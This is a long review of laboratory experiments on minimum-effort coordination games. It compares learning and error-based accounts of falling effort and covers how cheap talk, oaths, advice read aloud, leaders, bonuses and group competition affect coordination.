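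Effort started near the middle of the range in both versions, but the two had clearly separated by the fifth round. In the last three rounds, effort averaged 159 in the low-cost version and 126 in the high-cost version. Every choice in the low-cost version was above the midpoint of 140, and almost every choice in the high-cost version was below it.

Each version had only three sessions of ten people. Effort ended higher in all three low-cost sessions than in any of the three high-cost ones, which would happen by chance one time in twenty. Most people would also have guessed the direction of the result, so it seems safe to believe.

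The error account predicts average effort well. Using a single value of μ for both costs, Goeree and Holt calculated that effort should end at about 154 when the cost was low and 126 when it was high. The account predicts individual sessions less well. One high-cost session ended at 112, close to the lowest possible effort, while the other two ended at 131 and 135. That session had also begun lower than the others, and its players presumably became pessimistic early and stayed that way. A logit equilibrium can't capture this effect because it doesn't depend on earlier rounds.

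They then used the same μ to predict effort in a game they had not used to estimate it, played in random groups of three. Each cost was tested in one session of twelve people. When a step of effort cost half its benefit, average effort fell and ended close to the predicted 129. When it cost a tenth, effort rose as predicted, but it passed the predicted 154 and stayed at the ceiling of 170 from about the seventh round.

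Goeree and Holt see the effect of cost as evidence against theories in which players move towards the best reply to what they saw in the last round. They are right if players respond only to the partner they just met, because the best reply is to match that partner's effort, whatever effort costs. It is less clear that the result counts against Crawford's model, in which players take everyone in the room into account.

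A player matched with a random partner gains by raising effort until the chance that the partner's effort is higher has dropped to c/b, the cost of effort divided by its benefit. The best choice is therefore above three-quarters of the other players' efforts if that ratio is a quarter, but above only one quarter of them if it is three-quarters. Players who keep adjusting towards these targets drift up when the cost is low and down when it is high, by similar amounts, and average effort in the experiment moved in roughly this way. Both accounts can therefore explain the effect of cost in random pairs.

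Groups that stay together are harder for the learning model to explain. Their members hear the actual group minimum, and the rule for adjusting towards it doesn't include the cost of effort. Cost could matter only by changing the players' first choices, β or the random term, and the model doesn't specify how.

Myung and Romero (2013), in *Comparative Statics of the Minimum-Effort Coordination Game*, tested five costs of effort with 60 students in Los Angeles. The students played five blocks of 15 rounds in groups of four, with the groups reshuffled and the costs changed between blocks. Each one-step rise in the group's minimum effort earned every member 1,000 francs, an invented currency, and each step of a player's own effort cost that player between 50 and 990 francs.

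| Cost per step of effort | Average effort, last five rounds | Players at their group's minimum, first five rounds | Average payoff, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9 | 46% | 9,791 |
| 500 | 4.5 | 48% | 7,489 |
| 900 | 1.2 | 69% | 5,653 |
| 950 | 1.3 | 69% | 5,560 |
| 990 | 1.1 | 75% | 5,650 |

Higher costs clearly lowered effort, so a learning model with the same parameters at every cost can't be complete. But the potential predicts that effort in a group of four will fall to the bottom once the cost exceeds 250. Groups that paid 500 should therefore have ended there, like those that paid 900, yet they ended almost as high as those that paid 50. Effort at a cost of 500 was lower in the later blocks, so experience may bring groups closer to the prediction, but at about 3.5 it was still well above 1.

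Groups also settled faster when effort was expensive. At a cost of 50 francs per unit of effort, a player who picks 7 in a group with a minimum of 1 earns 300 francs less than by picking 1. At a cost of 990, the difference is 5,940 francs, so people stop experimenting quickly.

Myung and Romero conclude that groups don't converge when effort costs little, because the spread of choices stays wide. They seem to confuse the spread across all players with disagreement within groups. In the last five rounds of the version with the lowest effort cost, about 86% of players were at their own group's minimum, so most groups must have been close to agreement. If the spread across all players was still wide, the most likely reason is that different groups had settled on different numbers.

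They also found that the average payoff rose slightly when the cost went from 950 to 990. They suggest that very high costs can leave people better off because groups waste less before they settle. The rise is only 90 francs over 15 rounds, which could easily be chance. It is larger in the early rounds and among experienced players, but they treated each player as a separate observation in their tests, even though the four members of a group react to one another, and there were only about 15 groups at each cost.

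A group also loses little by getting stuck at the lowest level when effort is that expensive. If each unit of effort costs 990 francs, each person earns only 60 francs more when everyone picks 7 than when everyone picks 1. If each unit costs 50 francs, the difference is 5,700 francs.

### Where the two accounts part ways

Both accounts predict that effort falls in large groups, for a similar reason. The more people there are, the more likely one of them is to choose low effort. Their predictions differ for pairs who stay together and for the long run.

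The potential depends only on the payoffs and the number of players, so it is the same for fixed and random pairs. Crawford's learning rule does predict a difference, but in the wrong direction. Under the rule, effort doesn't drift in random pairs but should fall slowly in fixed pairs because they adjust towards their own minimum, as in the table of simulated rounds. In the experiments, most fixed pairs climbed to 7.

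Both accounts miss this because neither allows for a player picking 7 at a loss as a signal to the others. Crawford assumes that players ignore their own influence on what the others do next, which he considers plausible for the large groups he was modelling. The error account treats every round as if it were the only one. Such a signal makes sense with one partner, but it mostly wastes money with fourteen others, because all of them would have to respond to it.

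The learning model and the error account also disagree about whether a group can get stuck above the lowest effort level. In the learning model, the random term fades as players gain experience. If it fades fast enough, the group stays at whatever effort level it has reached, so one person's choice in the second round can lead two otherwise identical groups to different levels. In the error account, people never stop making errors, and a group of a given size can settle into only one pattern of choices, wherever it began.

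Crawford objects to the error account because players in the 1990s experiments mostly stopped varying their choices after a while. The results from the groups of three that got stuck at 170 in Virginia support his objection, as do those from Los Angeles, if the groups there did settle on different numbers. But in two twenty-round sessions that Goeree and Holt ran with random pairs, average choices levelled off after six or seven rounds without moving towards either end of the range. This pattern fits the error account, although it would look much the same if players had stopped learning.

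The learning model is harder to reconcile with the 1990 sessions in which extra effort was free for a while. Nearly everyone was choosing 7 by the end of those rounds. If players follow the learning rule with a small random term, effort should have stayed high for some time after the old costs came back, but it fell to the bottom again. The error account predicts this fall, because the old cost of 10 cents a step puts groups of that size far over the dividing line. The learning model could also explain it if we assume that the new payoff table revived everyone's doubts. Weber makes a similar assumption about newcomers who don't know a group's history. But nothing in the model explains why the doubts would come back.

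Neither account explains why effort jumped in Copenhagen each time the experimenters announced a fresh start. Players had already learned what to expect from each other, or at least from similar people, but they tried high numbers again.

Neither account explains much about first choices. The error account leaves them out, and the learning model takes them from the data. Crawford thinks theory alone can't do better. He points out that players could rationally expect 7 whenever the group has an even number of members and 1 whenever it has an odd number, because if they all expected this, they would all be right. Nobody believes that real people think this way, but we need evidence about people to rule it out.

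If the learning model is right, first choices matter a great deal. A group of fifteen who all began at 7, with no doubts about one another, would stay there. In the error account, the same group's effort would eventually fall, because someone would choose a lower number by mistake and the others would have reason to follow.

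## Does talking before the game prevent the fall?

Talking beforehand helps, but it doesn't reliably bring a large group to the highest effort. It has worked best in groups that stay together and hear the same message at the same time. Talk seems an obvious remedy because the players all want the same outcome and their only obstacle is doubt about each other.

### Why believe a message that costs nothing?

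Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and doesn't bind the sender. Someone who announces "I will pick 7" can still pick 1 without a penalty, so the other players have no obvious reason to believe the announcement.

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, nobody should believe a promise to stay silent, because confessing leaves the player better off whatever they promised. In a two-person minimum-effort game, if your partner believes your promise to pick 7 and picks 7 too, you earn 130 by keeping your word and at most 120 by breaking it. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2018) explain in *Coordination with Communication under Oath* that such a message is self-committing, which means that the sender wants to do what it announced if the listener trusts it. The economist Joseph Farrell argued in 1988 that being self-committing is enough to make a message credible.

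The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that a player may want others to choose high whatever that player intends to do. Devetag and Ortmann illustrate the objection with a stag hunt. Two players each earn 1,000 points if both take the risky option, and a player who takes the risk alone earns nothing. A player who plays safe earns 900 if the partner takes the risk and 700 if the partner also plays safe. Someone who has already decided to play safe therefore gains 200 points by talking the partner into the risk. Bold and cautious players would both announce the risky option, so the partner learns nothing from the announcement.

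In the stag hunt where the safe option pays 800 whatever the partner does, a cautious player gains nothing by misleading the partner. Clark, Kay and Sefton ran both versions of the game and found similar results when players could not send messages. According to Devetag and Ortmann, the comparison supported Aumann when both players could announce their intentions first.

The economist Gary Charness also tested the objection, in 2000. His result was presumably mixed, since Devetag and Ortmann count it in Aumann's favour, while Jacquemet and colleagues list it among the experiments that support Crawford's reply that cheap talk can reassure people anyway.

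The minimum-effort game with the 1990 payoffs is closer to the 800-point version. If you pick 1, you earn 70 whatever the others do. If you pick 4, you earn 100 as long as nobody picks a lower number, and you gain nothing more if the others pick 7. Announcing a higher number than you plan to pick helps you only if you suspect that the others will pick lower than the number they hear. You might then announce 7, hoping that they will pick at least 4.

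In this game, a player has little reason either to lie or to be honest, so a slight preference for telling the truth could be enough to make them honest. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling built such a preference into a model of players who reason only a few steps ahead about each other. In their model, announcing intentions helps when players share an interest in the same outcome, and when one player's higher choice both benefits the others and makes it more worthwhile for them to choose higher too. The minimum-effort game roughly meets these conditions.

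### One speaker, two speakers, nine speakers

Experiments with pairs suggest that messages work better when both people can send them. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross added messages to their 800-point stag hunt, in which pairs had mostly failed to coordinate without them. About 65% of outcomes were efficient when one player could announce a choice, and coordination failure disappeared when both could.

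A sender who gets no reply has to guess whether the message convinced the listener. If the listener repeats the message back, the sender has much less doubt.

In a larger group, many more messages have to agree. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) tested announcements with the 1990 payoff table. They ran eight sessions, each with nine people who played eight rounds. Before each round, every player announced a number from 1 to 7, and everyone saw how many people had announced each number. Each player then chose a number, which didn't have to match the one they had announced.

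Blume and Ortmann conclude that cheap talk helps groups coordinate on the efficient equilibrium. Devetag and Ortmann's survey describes the effect as quick, with improvement already in the first choices, but Ortmann co-wrote both works, so the two opinions aren't independent. In *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit conclude that the groups still found coordination difficult. They calculated from the players' earnings that everyone picked 7 in every round in only one of the eight sessions.

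The two judgements use different standards. A perfect session takes 72 choices of 7, from nine people over eight rounds, so a group could miss it because one person picked 6 once. Even a group that slips now and then does very well compared with large groups that can't talk. But most groups slipped at least once, even though all nine people could announce the same number before every round.

Players' actions often matched their messages, so widespread lying doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty. But players didn't all send the same message. Blume and Ortmann suggest that the risk in the game and the problem Aumann raised may explain why the messages differed.

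Unanimity is also hard to reach with nine people. If each independently announces 7 with 95% probability, all nine do so only 63% of the time. In the other rounds, at least one lower number appears on the screen, and anyone who believes it should lower their own choice to match. Announcements can therefore spread doubt as well as confidence. They may still save money in a group that fails to coordinate, because people who expect a 3 can avoid paying for a 7.

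### Advice that everyone hears

In *Talking ourselves to efficiency*, Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2008) let players write whatever they liked, but to their successors instead of each other. Groups of eight played ten rounds with the 1990 payoffs. Each player then left advice for a player in the next group, which played the same game and left advice in turn. Players earned their own payoffs plus their successor's, so they had a reason to give good advice.

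This arrangement avoids Aumann's objection, since the adviser has finished playing and gains nothing by misleading the successor. But an honest adviser may still recommend a low number. If advisers can reach only their own successors and fear that the other seven players will get pessimistic advice, a low number is the safer recommendation.

Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit report that the advice led groups to the efficient equilibrium only when every player received the advice of all the previous players and somebody read it aloud to the whole group. When the players all received the same advice on paper but nobody read it out, they found coordination difficult.

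Players in both conditions had the same information. But if you get the advice on paper, you may wonder whether the other players have read it, or whether they think you have. When somebody reads the advice aloud, all the players hear it and can see that the others hear it too, which makes it common knowledge.

The content of the advice also matters. According to Devetag and Ortmann, groups that received better advice were more likely to succeed. Reading advice aloud presumably makes discouraging advice common knowledge just as effectively as encouraging advice.

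### An instruction from outside

In Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit's experiment, the players sent no messages of their own. Students in Auckland played in groups of five for fifteen rounds, choosing efforts from 1.1 to 1.7 in steps of 0.1. Each player earned the group minimum minus half of their own effort, in New Zealand dollars. Raising effort by one step therefore cost half of what a one-step rise in the minimum paid, as in the 1990 experiment. After each round, the players saw all five choices.

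The players got no help for the first five rounds. The experimenters then handed out a message that told them to pick 1.7 in every round. It said that each would earn 85 cents if everybody complied, and that they would all earn less if even one person didn't. In some sessions the players received the message only on paper, knowing that everyone else had the same sheet. In others, an experimenter also read it aloud. The players got the message only once, then played ten more rounds.

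The experimenters also varied whether people stayed in the same group of five or joined a new one each round, drawn from the twenty or so people in the room. The table shows how often all five members of a group chose the top effort.

| Groups | Before the message | After the message on paper | After the message on paper and aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same five people throughout | 1% | 56% | 88% |
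| New group every round | 0% | 8% | 5% |

In the groups that stayed together and heard the message aloud, the minimum never fell below 1.6 afterwards. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit write that all seven of these groups were at 1.7 from the seventh round on, which would make the last figure in the top row at least 90%. The two statements don't quite agree, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. The researchers left out three other groups because the session ran late, and these also stayed at 1.7 for their remaining five rounds.

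With the paper alone, results in the fixed groups were much less consistent. More than half of the rounds ended at the highest effort, but 22% ended at one of the two lowest. The significance tests treat every choice as a separate observation, but the comparison is really between seven groups and eight. That is a small sample, though the gap is wide and Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher had found the same pattern.

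Reading aloud doesn't always make a difference. Bangun, Chaudhuri, Prak and Zhou gave a similar recommendation to pairs playing a stag hunt. More than 90% of the pairs reached the efficient outcome, and the recommendation worked whether or not it was fully common knowledge. Devetag and Ortmann suspect that the simpler task explains the contrast with the advice experiment. The number of players could also explain it, because in a pair only one other person needs to take the message seriously.

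### What people expected the others to do

Just before and just after the message, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit paid the players to predict the average effort in the next round. A prediction of 1.7 means the player expects everyone to choose the top effort. In fixed groups, 17% of players predicted this before the message, 63% after the message on paper, and 83% after the reading.

The difference between 63% and 83% was not statistically significant, yet behaviour differed a lot. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose players pick 1.7 only if they expect everyone else to, so each does so with a probability of 63% or 83%. The chance that all four others pick it is then 16% or 47%. With these payoffs, the top effort beats the lowest when that chance is above 50%. Giving the message only on paper leaves a group of five far below this threshold, while reading it aloud brings the group close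 to it.

In groups that changed every round, about half the players predicted 1.7 after either version of the message. By the same calculation, the chance that the other four would all choose 1.7 was 6%. Effort rose sharply in the first round after the message and then fell again, and only a cash bonus kept it high.

In one additional session with changing groups, the experimenters announced the bonus only on paper, and players did no better than with the recommendation. The session had only fifteen people, but it suggests that even real money can fail to change behaviour if people aren't sure that everyone else has noticed the offer.

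One reason changing groups did so much worse with the same message is that a single holdout affects more people. Suppose one person in a room of twenty ignores the message and keeps picking 1.1. In fixed groups, this person holds down the minimum for the same four people every round. When groups change, each of the other nineteen has a 4 in 19 chance of being grouped with the holdout in any round, so after four rounds about 61% of them have met the holdout at least once. They may then lower their own effort in groups where everybody else was willing to pick 1.7.

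As with the pairs in the 1990 experiment, a player who keeps choosing a high number as a signal also gains less from it when the next round is with different people. These results come from only two sessions of twenty people for each version of the message.

### Paying to be heard

A message should be more convincing when the sender would pay for it only if they meant it. In 1993, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil auctioned the right to play a coordination game, and in 1996, Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer charged players a fixed price to play. Devetag and Ortmann report that both methods overcame coordination failure completely.

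Suppose players had to pay 80 cents to play the game with the 1990 payoff table. A player who then picked 1 would earn 70 cents and be certain to lose 10, so it would make no sense to pay and pick 1. If everyone has paid, each player can infer that the others plan to pick higher numbers. Cachon and Camerer attribute the effect to loss avoidance, meaning that people avoid choices that are sure to lose money and expect others to avoid them too.

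Much of this evidence comes from median games, where a single low choice does less harm, but Cachon and Camerer also found the effect under the minimum rule.

An entry fee also differs from a charge for each message, because everyone in the game has paid it and players don't have to guess why someone is silent. When messages are optional but free, people in stag hunts regularly send them, and talk still helps. A small charge per message could undermine this, because each player might leave it to the others to pay for reassurance. The others then couldn't tell whether a silent player was pessimistic or saving money.

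### Swearing to tell the truth

An oath strengthens a message without attaching a monetary cost to it. The oath that Jacquemet and colleagues tested in Paris is the closest laboratory analogue of a signed pledge, but their two-player game differs from the minimum-effort game in several ways.

The receiver can play safe, which pays the receiver €9.75 and the sender €3. If the receiver trusts a reliable sender, the receiver gets €10 and the sender gets €5. If the sender is unreliable, the receiver gets €3 and the sender gets €4.75. Senders therefore never gain by being unreliable, but the receiver risks €6.75 to gain €0.25, so trusting has the higher expected payoff only if the sender is more than 96% likely to be reliable. Before each round, the sender either announced a choice or sent a message that didn't specify one. Players kept their roles for ten rounds and had a new partner each time.

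In the oath sessions, an experimenter met each person alone before the experiment and asked them to sign a form headed "solemn oath", swearing on their honour to tell the truth throughout the experiment. They didn't yet know what the experiment was about, and they could refuse without losing any money. Of the 60 people asked, 54 signed, and the analysis includes all 60.

| | Messages, no oath | Messages and oath | Oath, no messages | Neither |
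|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver trusted | 59% | 77% | 43% | 49% |
| Sender was reliable | 80% | 93% | 84% | 81% |
| Efficient outcome | 53% | 75% | 36% | 41% |

When players could send messages, those who had taken the oath announced the reliable choice more often, kept to what they had said more often, and trusted each other's messages more. The oath made no significant difference when players couldn't send messages, so it doesn't seem to have made people more cooperative in general.

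When Jacquemet and colleagues dropped the oath and changed only the wording of the messages, from "I will choose" to "I promise to choose", nothing improved. Senders were reliable in 7.5 out of 10 rounds with the promises and in 8 without them. The test had only 40 people, but it gives no reason to think stronger wording is enough.

Some receivers still played safe under oath. In a related experiment, the efficient outcome occurred only 77% of the time even when receivers faced a computer they knew would always be reliable. The oath had therefore removed about all the distrust it could, and the remaining receivers probably played safe for some reason other than doubt about their partners.

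Each condition had only three sessions of twenty people. The sessions without the oath took place in 2009 and early 2010, and the last one with it took place in 2012. The groups might therefore have differed for reasons other than the oath, though this is less likely because the effect was large and appeared only when players could send messages.

By the earlier calculation for the 1990 payoffs, the 93% reliability seen with the oath in Paris would be just enough for a group of eight, which needs 91%, but not for a group of fifteen, which needs 95%. The sender in Paris also had an easier task, because being reliable was the sender's best choice whatever the receiver did. A player in a minimum-effort game can honestly announce 7 and then choose a lower number after seeing somebody else announce 4.

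The experimenters also told people that nobody else would learn whether they had signed, so receivers could only guess that their partners had sworn the same oath. A public oath might have worked better because receivers would have known their partners had signed, or worse if people had signed only because others were watching.

### Speaking, hearing and timing

Among larger groups, the best results came when somebody read a message aloud to all the players. Hearing the message together seems to matter more than having everyone speak. The Auckland players said nothing to each other, yet their fixed groups did better than the groups of nine in which everybody announced a number. The groups of nine were larger and their messages could disagree, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hearing a message together. But a single instruction, like a leader's speech, gives players one number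 to aim for, and nobody can weaken it by announcing a lower one.

The Auckland results also suggest that talk can work after the first failure, since the message worked in groups that had already played five poor rounds. But those groups had not fallen to the lowest effort. Their average minimum was about 1.3, or 3 on the usual scale from 1 to 7, and some players were still choosing high numbers. A group that has spent several rounds at the lowest effort would be harder to persuade, since its members have seen each other give up.

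## Do leaders and bonuses raise effort?

Groups can recover from the lowest effort when one member writes to the others before every round, especially if the group elected that person and the bonus for coordinating goes up at the same time. Leaders who can only suggest a number or set an example have raised effort much less. Most of the evidence comes from groups of four or five, so it is less clear how much a leader could help a group of fifteen.

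In most of these experiments, a leader is a player who earns the same payoffs as everyone else but speaks or chooses before the others choose. Usually only the experimenter can change the payoffs, though in some versions a player in the role of manager can.

### Credit for having a small group

In *The Illusion of Leadership*, Weber, Camerer and colleagues (1996) had people play two or three rounds of a minimum-effort game in a small or a large group. They then picked one player at random to make a speech urging everyone to choose the efficient effort. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013) reports that the speech worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten.

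Weber and colleagues had predicted that small groups would coordinate better than large ones after a leader's speech, because they also do so without one. But the players thought the small groups had done better because their leaders were more effective. Leaders were chosen at random, so the large groups are unlikely to have had worse speakers.

In the 1996 version's second experiment, both large and small groups coordinated efficiently, but players gave the second leader less credit than the first.

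People's opinions of a leader are therefore poor evidence of what the leader achieved. A better test compares groups of the same size with and without a leader. The speech was a weak form of leadership, since a randomly chosen player gave it once, after play had begun. Its failure in groups of ten doesn't show that a leader who keeps talking to the group would fail too.

### Setting an example

If one player publicly chooses 7 before the rest, the others have one fewer person to worry about. In a group of four with the 1990 payoffs and no leader, choosing 7 makes sense if each of the other three is at least 79% likely to choose it. With a leader, each follower is unsure about only two players, so the threshold falls to 71%, though the leader still depends on all three followers.

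In a group of fifteen, the same step lowers the required probability only from 95.2% to 94.8%. Setting an example can make a big difference in a large group only if it changes what people expect of each other.

Cartwright and colleagues tested leadership by example with 96 people in groups of four. Everyone played three versions of the game for ten rounds each, in a new group each time. In one version, all four chose simultaneously. In another, the computer randomly picked a leader, who chose first. In the third, whoever chose first became the leader. A further 12 groups of three played without a leader, to isolate the effect of having one fewer player.

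On the scale of the 1990 table, players in groups of four earned an average of 69 a round without a leader, 74 with an assigned leader and 80 with a volunteer. Leaders therefore helped, but players in groups of three earned more, an average of 87, without one.

Followers did respond when the leader set a good example. When the leader chose 7, followers chose 5.5 on average, compared with 3.0 in leaderless groups of four and 4.2 in leaderless groups of three. Leaders may have chosen 7 more often in groups that were already doing well, so the first round is a fairer test. In that round, followers of a leader who chose 7 averaged 5.2, while players without a leader averaged about 4.3 in groups of either size.

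Among groups with a leader, 37 had a minimum effort of 1, the lowest level, at some point. Of these, 12 later recovered to a minimum of 5 or more in at least one round. In all 12, the rise followed a round in which a leader chose 6 or 7. None of the roughly 25 leaderless groups that reached 1 recovered this far.

Cartwright and colleagues think leaders were more to blame than followers for the modest overall result. Leaders chose 7 in only about a third of rounds, perhaps because they gained so little by it. Averaged over both kinds of leader, those who chose 7 earned about 73, when they could have had 70 for certain by choosing 1. Their followers earned about 88, because they could choose a lower number if they doubted each other.

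Volunteers did not do significantly better than assigned leaders. They chose effort level 1 in 57 of 240 rounds, almost exactly as often as assigned leaders did. This may be because someone who has already decided on 1 loses nothing by volunteering to go first, and someone who believes in leading by example might still wait for another person to take the risk.

Unpublished work by Coelho, Danilov and Irlenbusch, described by Cartwright and colleagues, suggests that leading by example may work in larger groups. Each group of ten was led throughout by the member with the best test score. Efficiency rose at once, then held if players could see the minimum effort in earlier rounds and declined if they couldn't.

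### Speaking or acting first in a harsher game

Leaders have a harder job when effort costs almost as much as it brings in. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, compared leaders who speak with leaders who choose first in such a game. Players in groups of four chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, and each earned

**200 + 6 × (group minimum) − 5 × (own effort)**

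Each player earns 240 if everyone chooses 40, and 200 if everyone chooses 0. A player who chooses 40 when somebody else chooses 0 earns nothing. Choosing 40 is therefore worth the risk only if the player is more than 83% sure that all three others will do the same, compared with 50% under the 1990 payoffs.

Some leaders suggested a number to the group, then chose at the same time as everyone else and could ignore their own suggestion. Others chose first, and the followers saw their choice. Leaders were picked at random and kept the role for ten rounds. Some groups had a leader from the start, while others got one after ten rounds. The table leaves out three groups that got a leader late but had not fallen to 0.

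| Groups | Number of groups | Minimum above 0 after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 35 | 3 |
| Leader suggests a number, from the start | 14 | 4 |
| Leader chooses first, from the start | 14 | 5 |
| Leader suggests a number, after a collapse | 14 | 0 |
| Leader chooses first, after a collapse | 13 | 0 |

Leaders prevented some collapses but reversed none. In groups that had already collapsed, average effort rose more when a leader first appeared than when a new block of rounds started without one, but the minimum soon returned to 0. When Dong and colleagues removed the leader from the nine groups that had avoided a collapse, only five still had a minimum above 0 ten rounds later.

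To see why leaders failed, Dong and colleagues asked followers in every round how they would respond to each number the leader might suggest or choose. Most followers either matched the leader's number or chose 0 regardless. In groups that had already played ten rounds, about 30% of followers would have chosen 0 in the leader's first round even if the leader had suggested 40. By the leader's tenth round, that share had risen to about 75%.

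If each of three followers has a 30% chance of refusing, the chance that none refuses is only 34%, far below the 83% a leader needs. Dong and colleagues did a similar calculation with the actual answers and found that 0 was the best choice for both leaders and followers, even in groups that had a leader from the start. They mostly blame followers, whereas Cartwright and colleagues blame leaders. This difference probably comes from the payoffs, since a bold leader could roughly break even under the 1990 payoffs.

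Followers responded more to a leader who chose first than to one who only suggested a number. They had good reason to discount suggestions, because leaders often ignored their own. In groups that had a leader who only made suggestions from the start, leaders suggested an average effort of 30 in the first round but chose an average of only 21. Exaggerating can benefit the leader at first, but a follower who pays for an effort of 40 because the leader suggested it will be slower to believe the next suggestion.

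Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, studied the same problem in a joint-investment game where only the leader knew how good the returns were. To protect their credibility, leaders sometimes held back advice to invest, even when giving it might have been profitable for them.

Dong and colleagues also found that partly successful leadership can leave players earning less than if they had all made no effort. Groups that had a leader for part of the game earned about 191 points a round, not significantly more than the 183 in groups that never had one. Everyone could have earned 200 by always choosing 0.

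### Raising the bonus

The economists Jordi Brandts and David Cooper designed the harsh payoffs above to trap groups at the lowest effort, so that they could test ways to raise it. They present the game as a struggling firm in which employees choose how many hours to work hard. Every employee earns a bonus for each hour put in by whoever works hard for the fewest hours. Raising the bonus from 6 makes high effort a better bet.

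In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), Brandts and Cooper raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 after groups had settled on a poor outcome. Coordination improved, but large increases helped no more than small ones. Later cutting the bonus had little effect on groups that had reached a higher effort.

The size of the bonus increase made surprisingly little difference. At a bonus of 8, a player has to be 63% sure that the other three will match a higher effort before it is worth the risk, compared with only 36% at a bonus of 14. If players were weighing the odds this way, 14 should have worked much better. Perhaps the increase mattered mainly because everybody noticed it at once and took it as an occasion to try again. Effort also jumped at each restart in the Copenhagen experiments, which suggests that people look for such occasions, though those jumps didn't last.

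The lasting effect of a temporary bonus is also hard to explain with the error account. Under that account, a group of four should end at the lowest effort unless the bonus is more than four times the cost of effort. Here the bonus would have to be above 20, so even 14 was too low. The learning account fits better because it allows a group to stay at a good level once its members have stopped doubting each other.

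Effort did collapse in the 1990 experiment once it stopped being free, but those groups were about four times as large as the groups with bonuses. The players with bonuses had also shown each other that they would take a risk, because each hour of effort still cost them 5 points while the bonus was high.

### Messages and elections

In *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* (2007), Brandts and Cooper next let a player act as a manager who could set the bonus and send messages to the employees. Despite the title's emphasis on messages, 9 of the 27 groups whose manager could send them stayed at the lowest effort for the last five rounds.

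Managers in that experiment might have changed the bonus and their messages at the same time. *Legitimacy, Communication and Leadership in the Turnaround Game* (Brandts, Cooper and Weber, 2014) separated the two by assigning bonuses and leaders independently. First, 59 groups of five played six rounds with a bonus of 6. After those rounds, 55 of the groups had a minimum effort of 0. The groups then played twelve more rounds, some with a bonus of 10. Some groups had a leader, who could type a message to the others before each round and then chose an effort along with them.

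Some leaders were picked at random, and group members elected the rest. Before voting, members saw each candidate's trivia quiz score and average effort in the first six rounds. The table shows the average group minimum in the last six rounds, when the highest possible was 40.

| Leader | Bonus stays at 6 | Bonus rises to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.2 |
| Picked at random | 19.8 | 30.3 |
| Elected | 25.5 | 38.7 |

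A randomly chosen leader raised effort much more than the bonus did. Combining the two raised it more than either did alone, and every group with both an elected leader and the higher bonus stayed at an effort level of 40 for a long stretch. Each combination had only nine or ten groups, but the gap between groups with and without leaders is very large.

The comparison is specific to this bonus and these conditions. Players saw only the group minimum after each round, which Brandts and colleagues say makes recovery harder. If you raise your effort from 0 to 10 and one person stays at 0, the minimum is still 0 and nobody else can see that you tried. A higher bonus gives people a reason to raise their effort but no way to agree on when to do it, whereas a message can get everyone to raise it in the same round.

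Randomly chosen leaders succeeded with a bonus of 6 in the experiment by Brandts and colleagues, but leaders failed in the one by Dong and colleagues, which used the same payoffs, smaller groups and fuller feedback. Dong's leaders could suggest only a number, and none of them got a failing group to recover. The most likely reason is that Brandts's leaders could write freely, so they could explain why everyone should raise their effort together. Brandts's groups had also failed for only six rounds instead of ten, which may have made them easier to persuade.

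Elected leaders did better because they sent more of the messages that help a group coordinate. Groups tended to elect people with higher quiz scores and higher earlier effort, but leaders with these traits weren't more effective. Followers also didn't respond more strongly to the same message when it came from an elected leader. Brandts and colleagues suggest that winning an election makes leaders feel responsible, so they try harder. The evidence on why elected leaders did better is weaker than the comparison of effort levels, because the experimenters could randomly assign elections but not the messages people wrote.

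Most of the leaders in these studies were students. Cartwright and colleagues report that messages were relatively effective in Cooper's 2006 study of experienced managers, so they presumably also help when the leaders aren't students.

### Helping the weakest player

If effort is harder for one member than for the others, a message may not be enough to raise the group's minimum effort. A stronger member can instead make the weaker member's work easier, and may benefit overall if the minimum rises enough to outweigh what the stronger member gives up to help.

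Brandts, Cooper, Fatas and Qi tested this in *Stand by Me* (2014). Each group had one player with low effort costs and three with high costs. The starting bonus was so low that the high-cost players did best by choosing the lowest effort, whatever anyone else did. The experimenters then raised the bonus enough to make coordination on high effort possible. In some groups, the low-cost player could give up some of their own productivity to lower the others' costs.

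When the strong players could change the amount of help every round, groups did no better than without help, and possibly slightly worse. The strong players did help, and the weak ones responded. But many of the strong players kept raising and lowering their help, and each cut lowered the group minimum by more than an equal increase raised it, so the minimum fell over time.

Strong players might have kept adjusting their help because their group was failing, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that inconsistent help caused the failures. To test this, the experimenters ran another version in which strong players had to choose a level of help, which could be zero, and keep to it for an extended period. Minimum effort was then significantly higher than with no help or with adjustable help. Once a group had settled at a high effort, later cuts in help did little to lower it.

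The researchers repeated the test with a more direct kind of help, in which the strong player did part of the weak players' work. Without commitment, minimum effort was far lower than in groups with no help. Commitment again improved the results.

The researchers attribute the failures to over-optimism. A strong player sees effort rise, concludes that the others have learned to choose high numbers, and withdraws help before they have. A learning model that includes over-optimism reproduces the differences between the versions, and adding a desire to return kindness doesn't improve the fit. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers fitted the model to the same results it is meant to explain. The evidence for the finding about commitment is stronger because it comes from a direct comparison.

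The pattern was similar in the 2007 experiment, where managers changed the bonus in almost two-thirds of rounds. Those who changed it less often than the median manager earned about 50% more than the rest. Here too, managers might have kept changing the bonus because their groups were failing, and there is no comparison with forced commitment to rule this out.

### Competing with another group

A rival group can also raise effort. In *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002) paired seven-person groups of students in Barcelona. Each group played ten rounds with the 1990 payoff table, but only the group with the higher minimum got paid. If the groups tied, everyone got half the usual payoff.

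The average group minimum started at about 3. By the last round, it had risen to 4.1 with competition and fallen to about 2.2 without it. Telling groups about each other's minimum without making them compete did not change effort.

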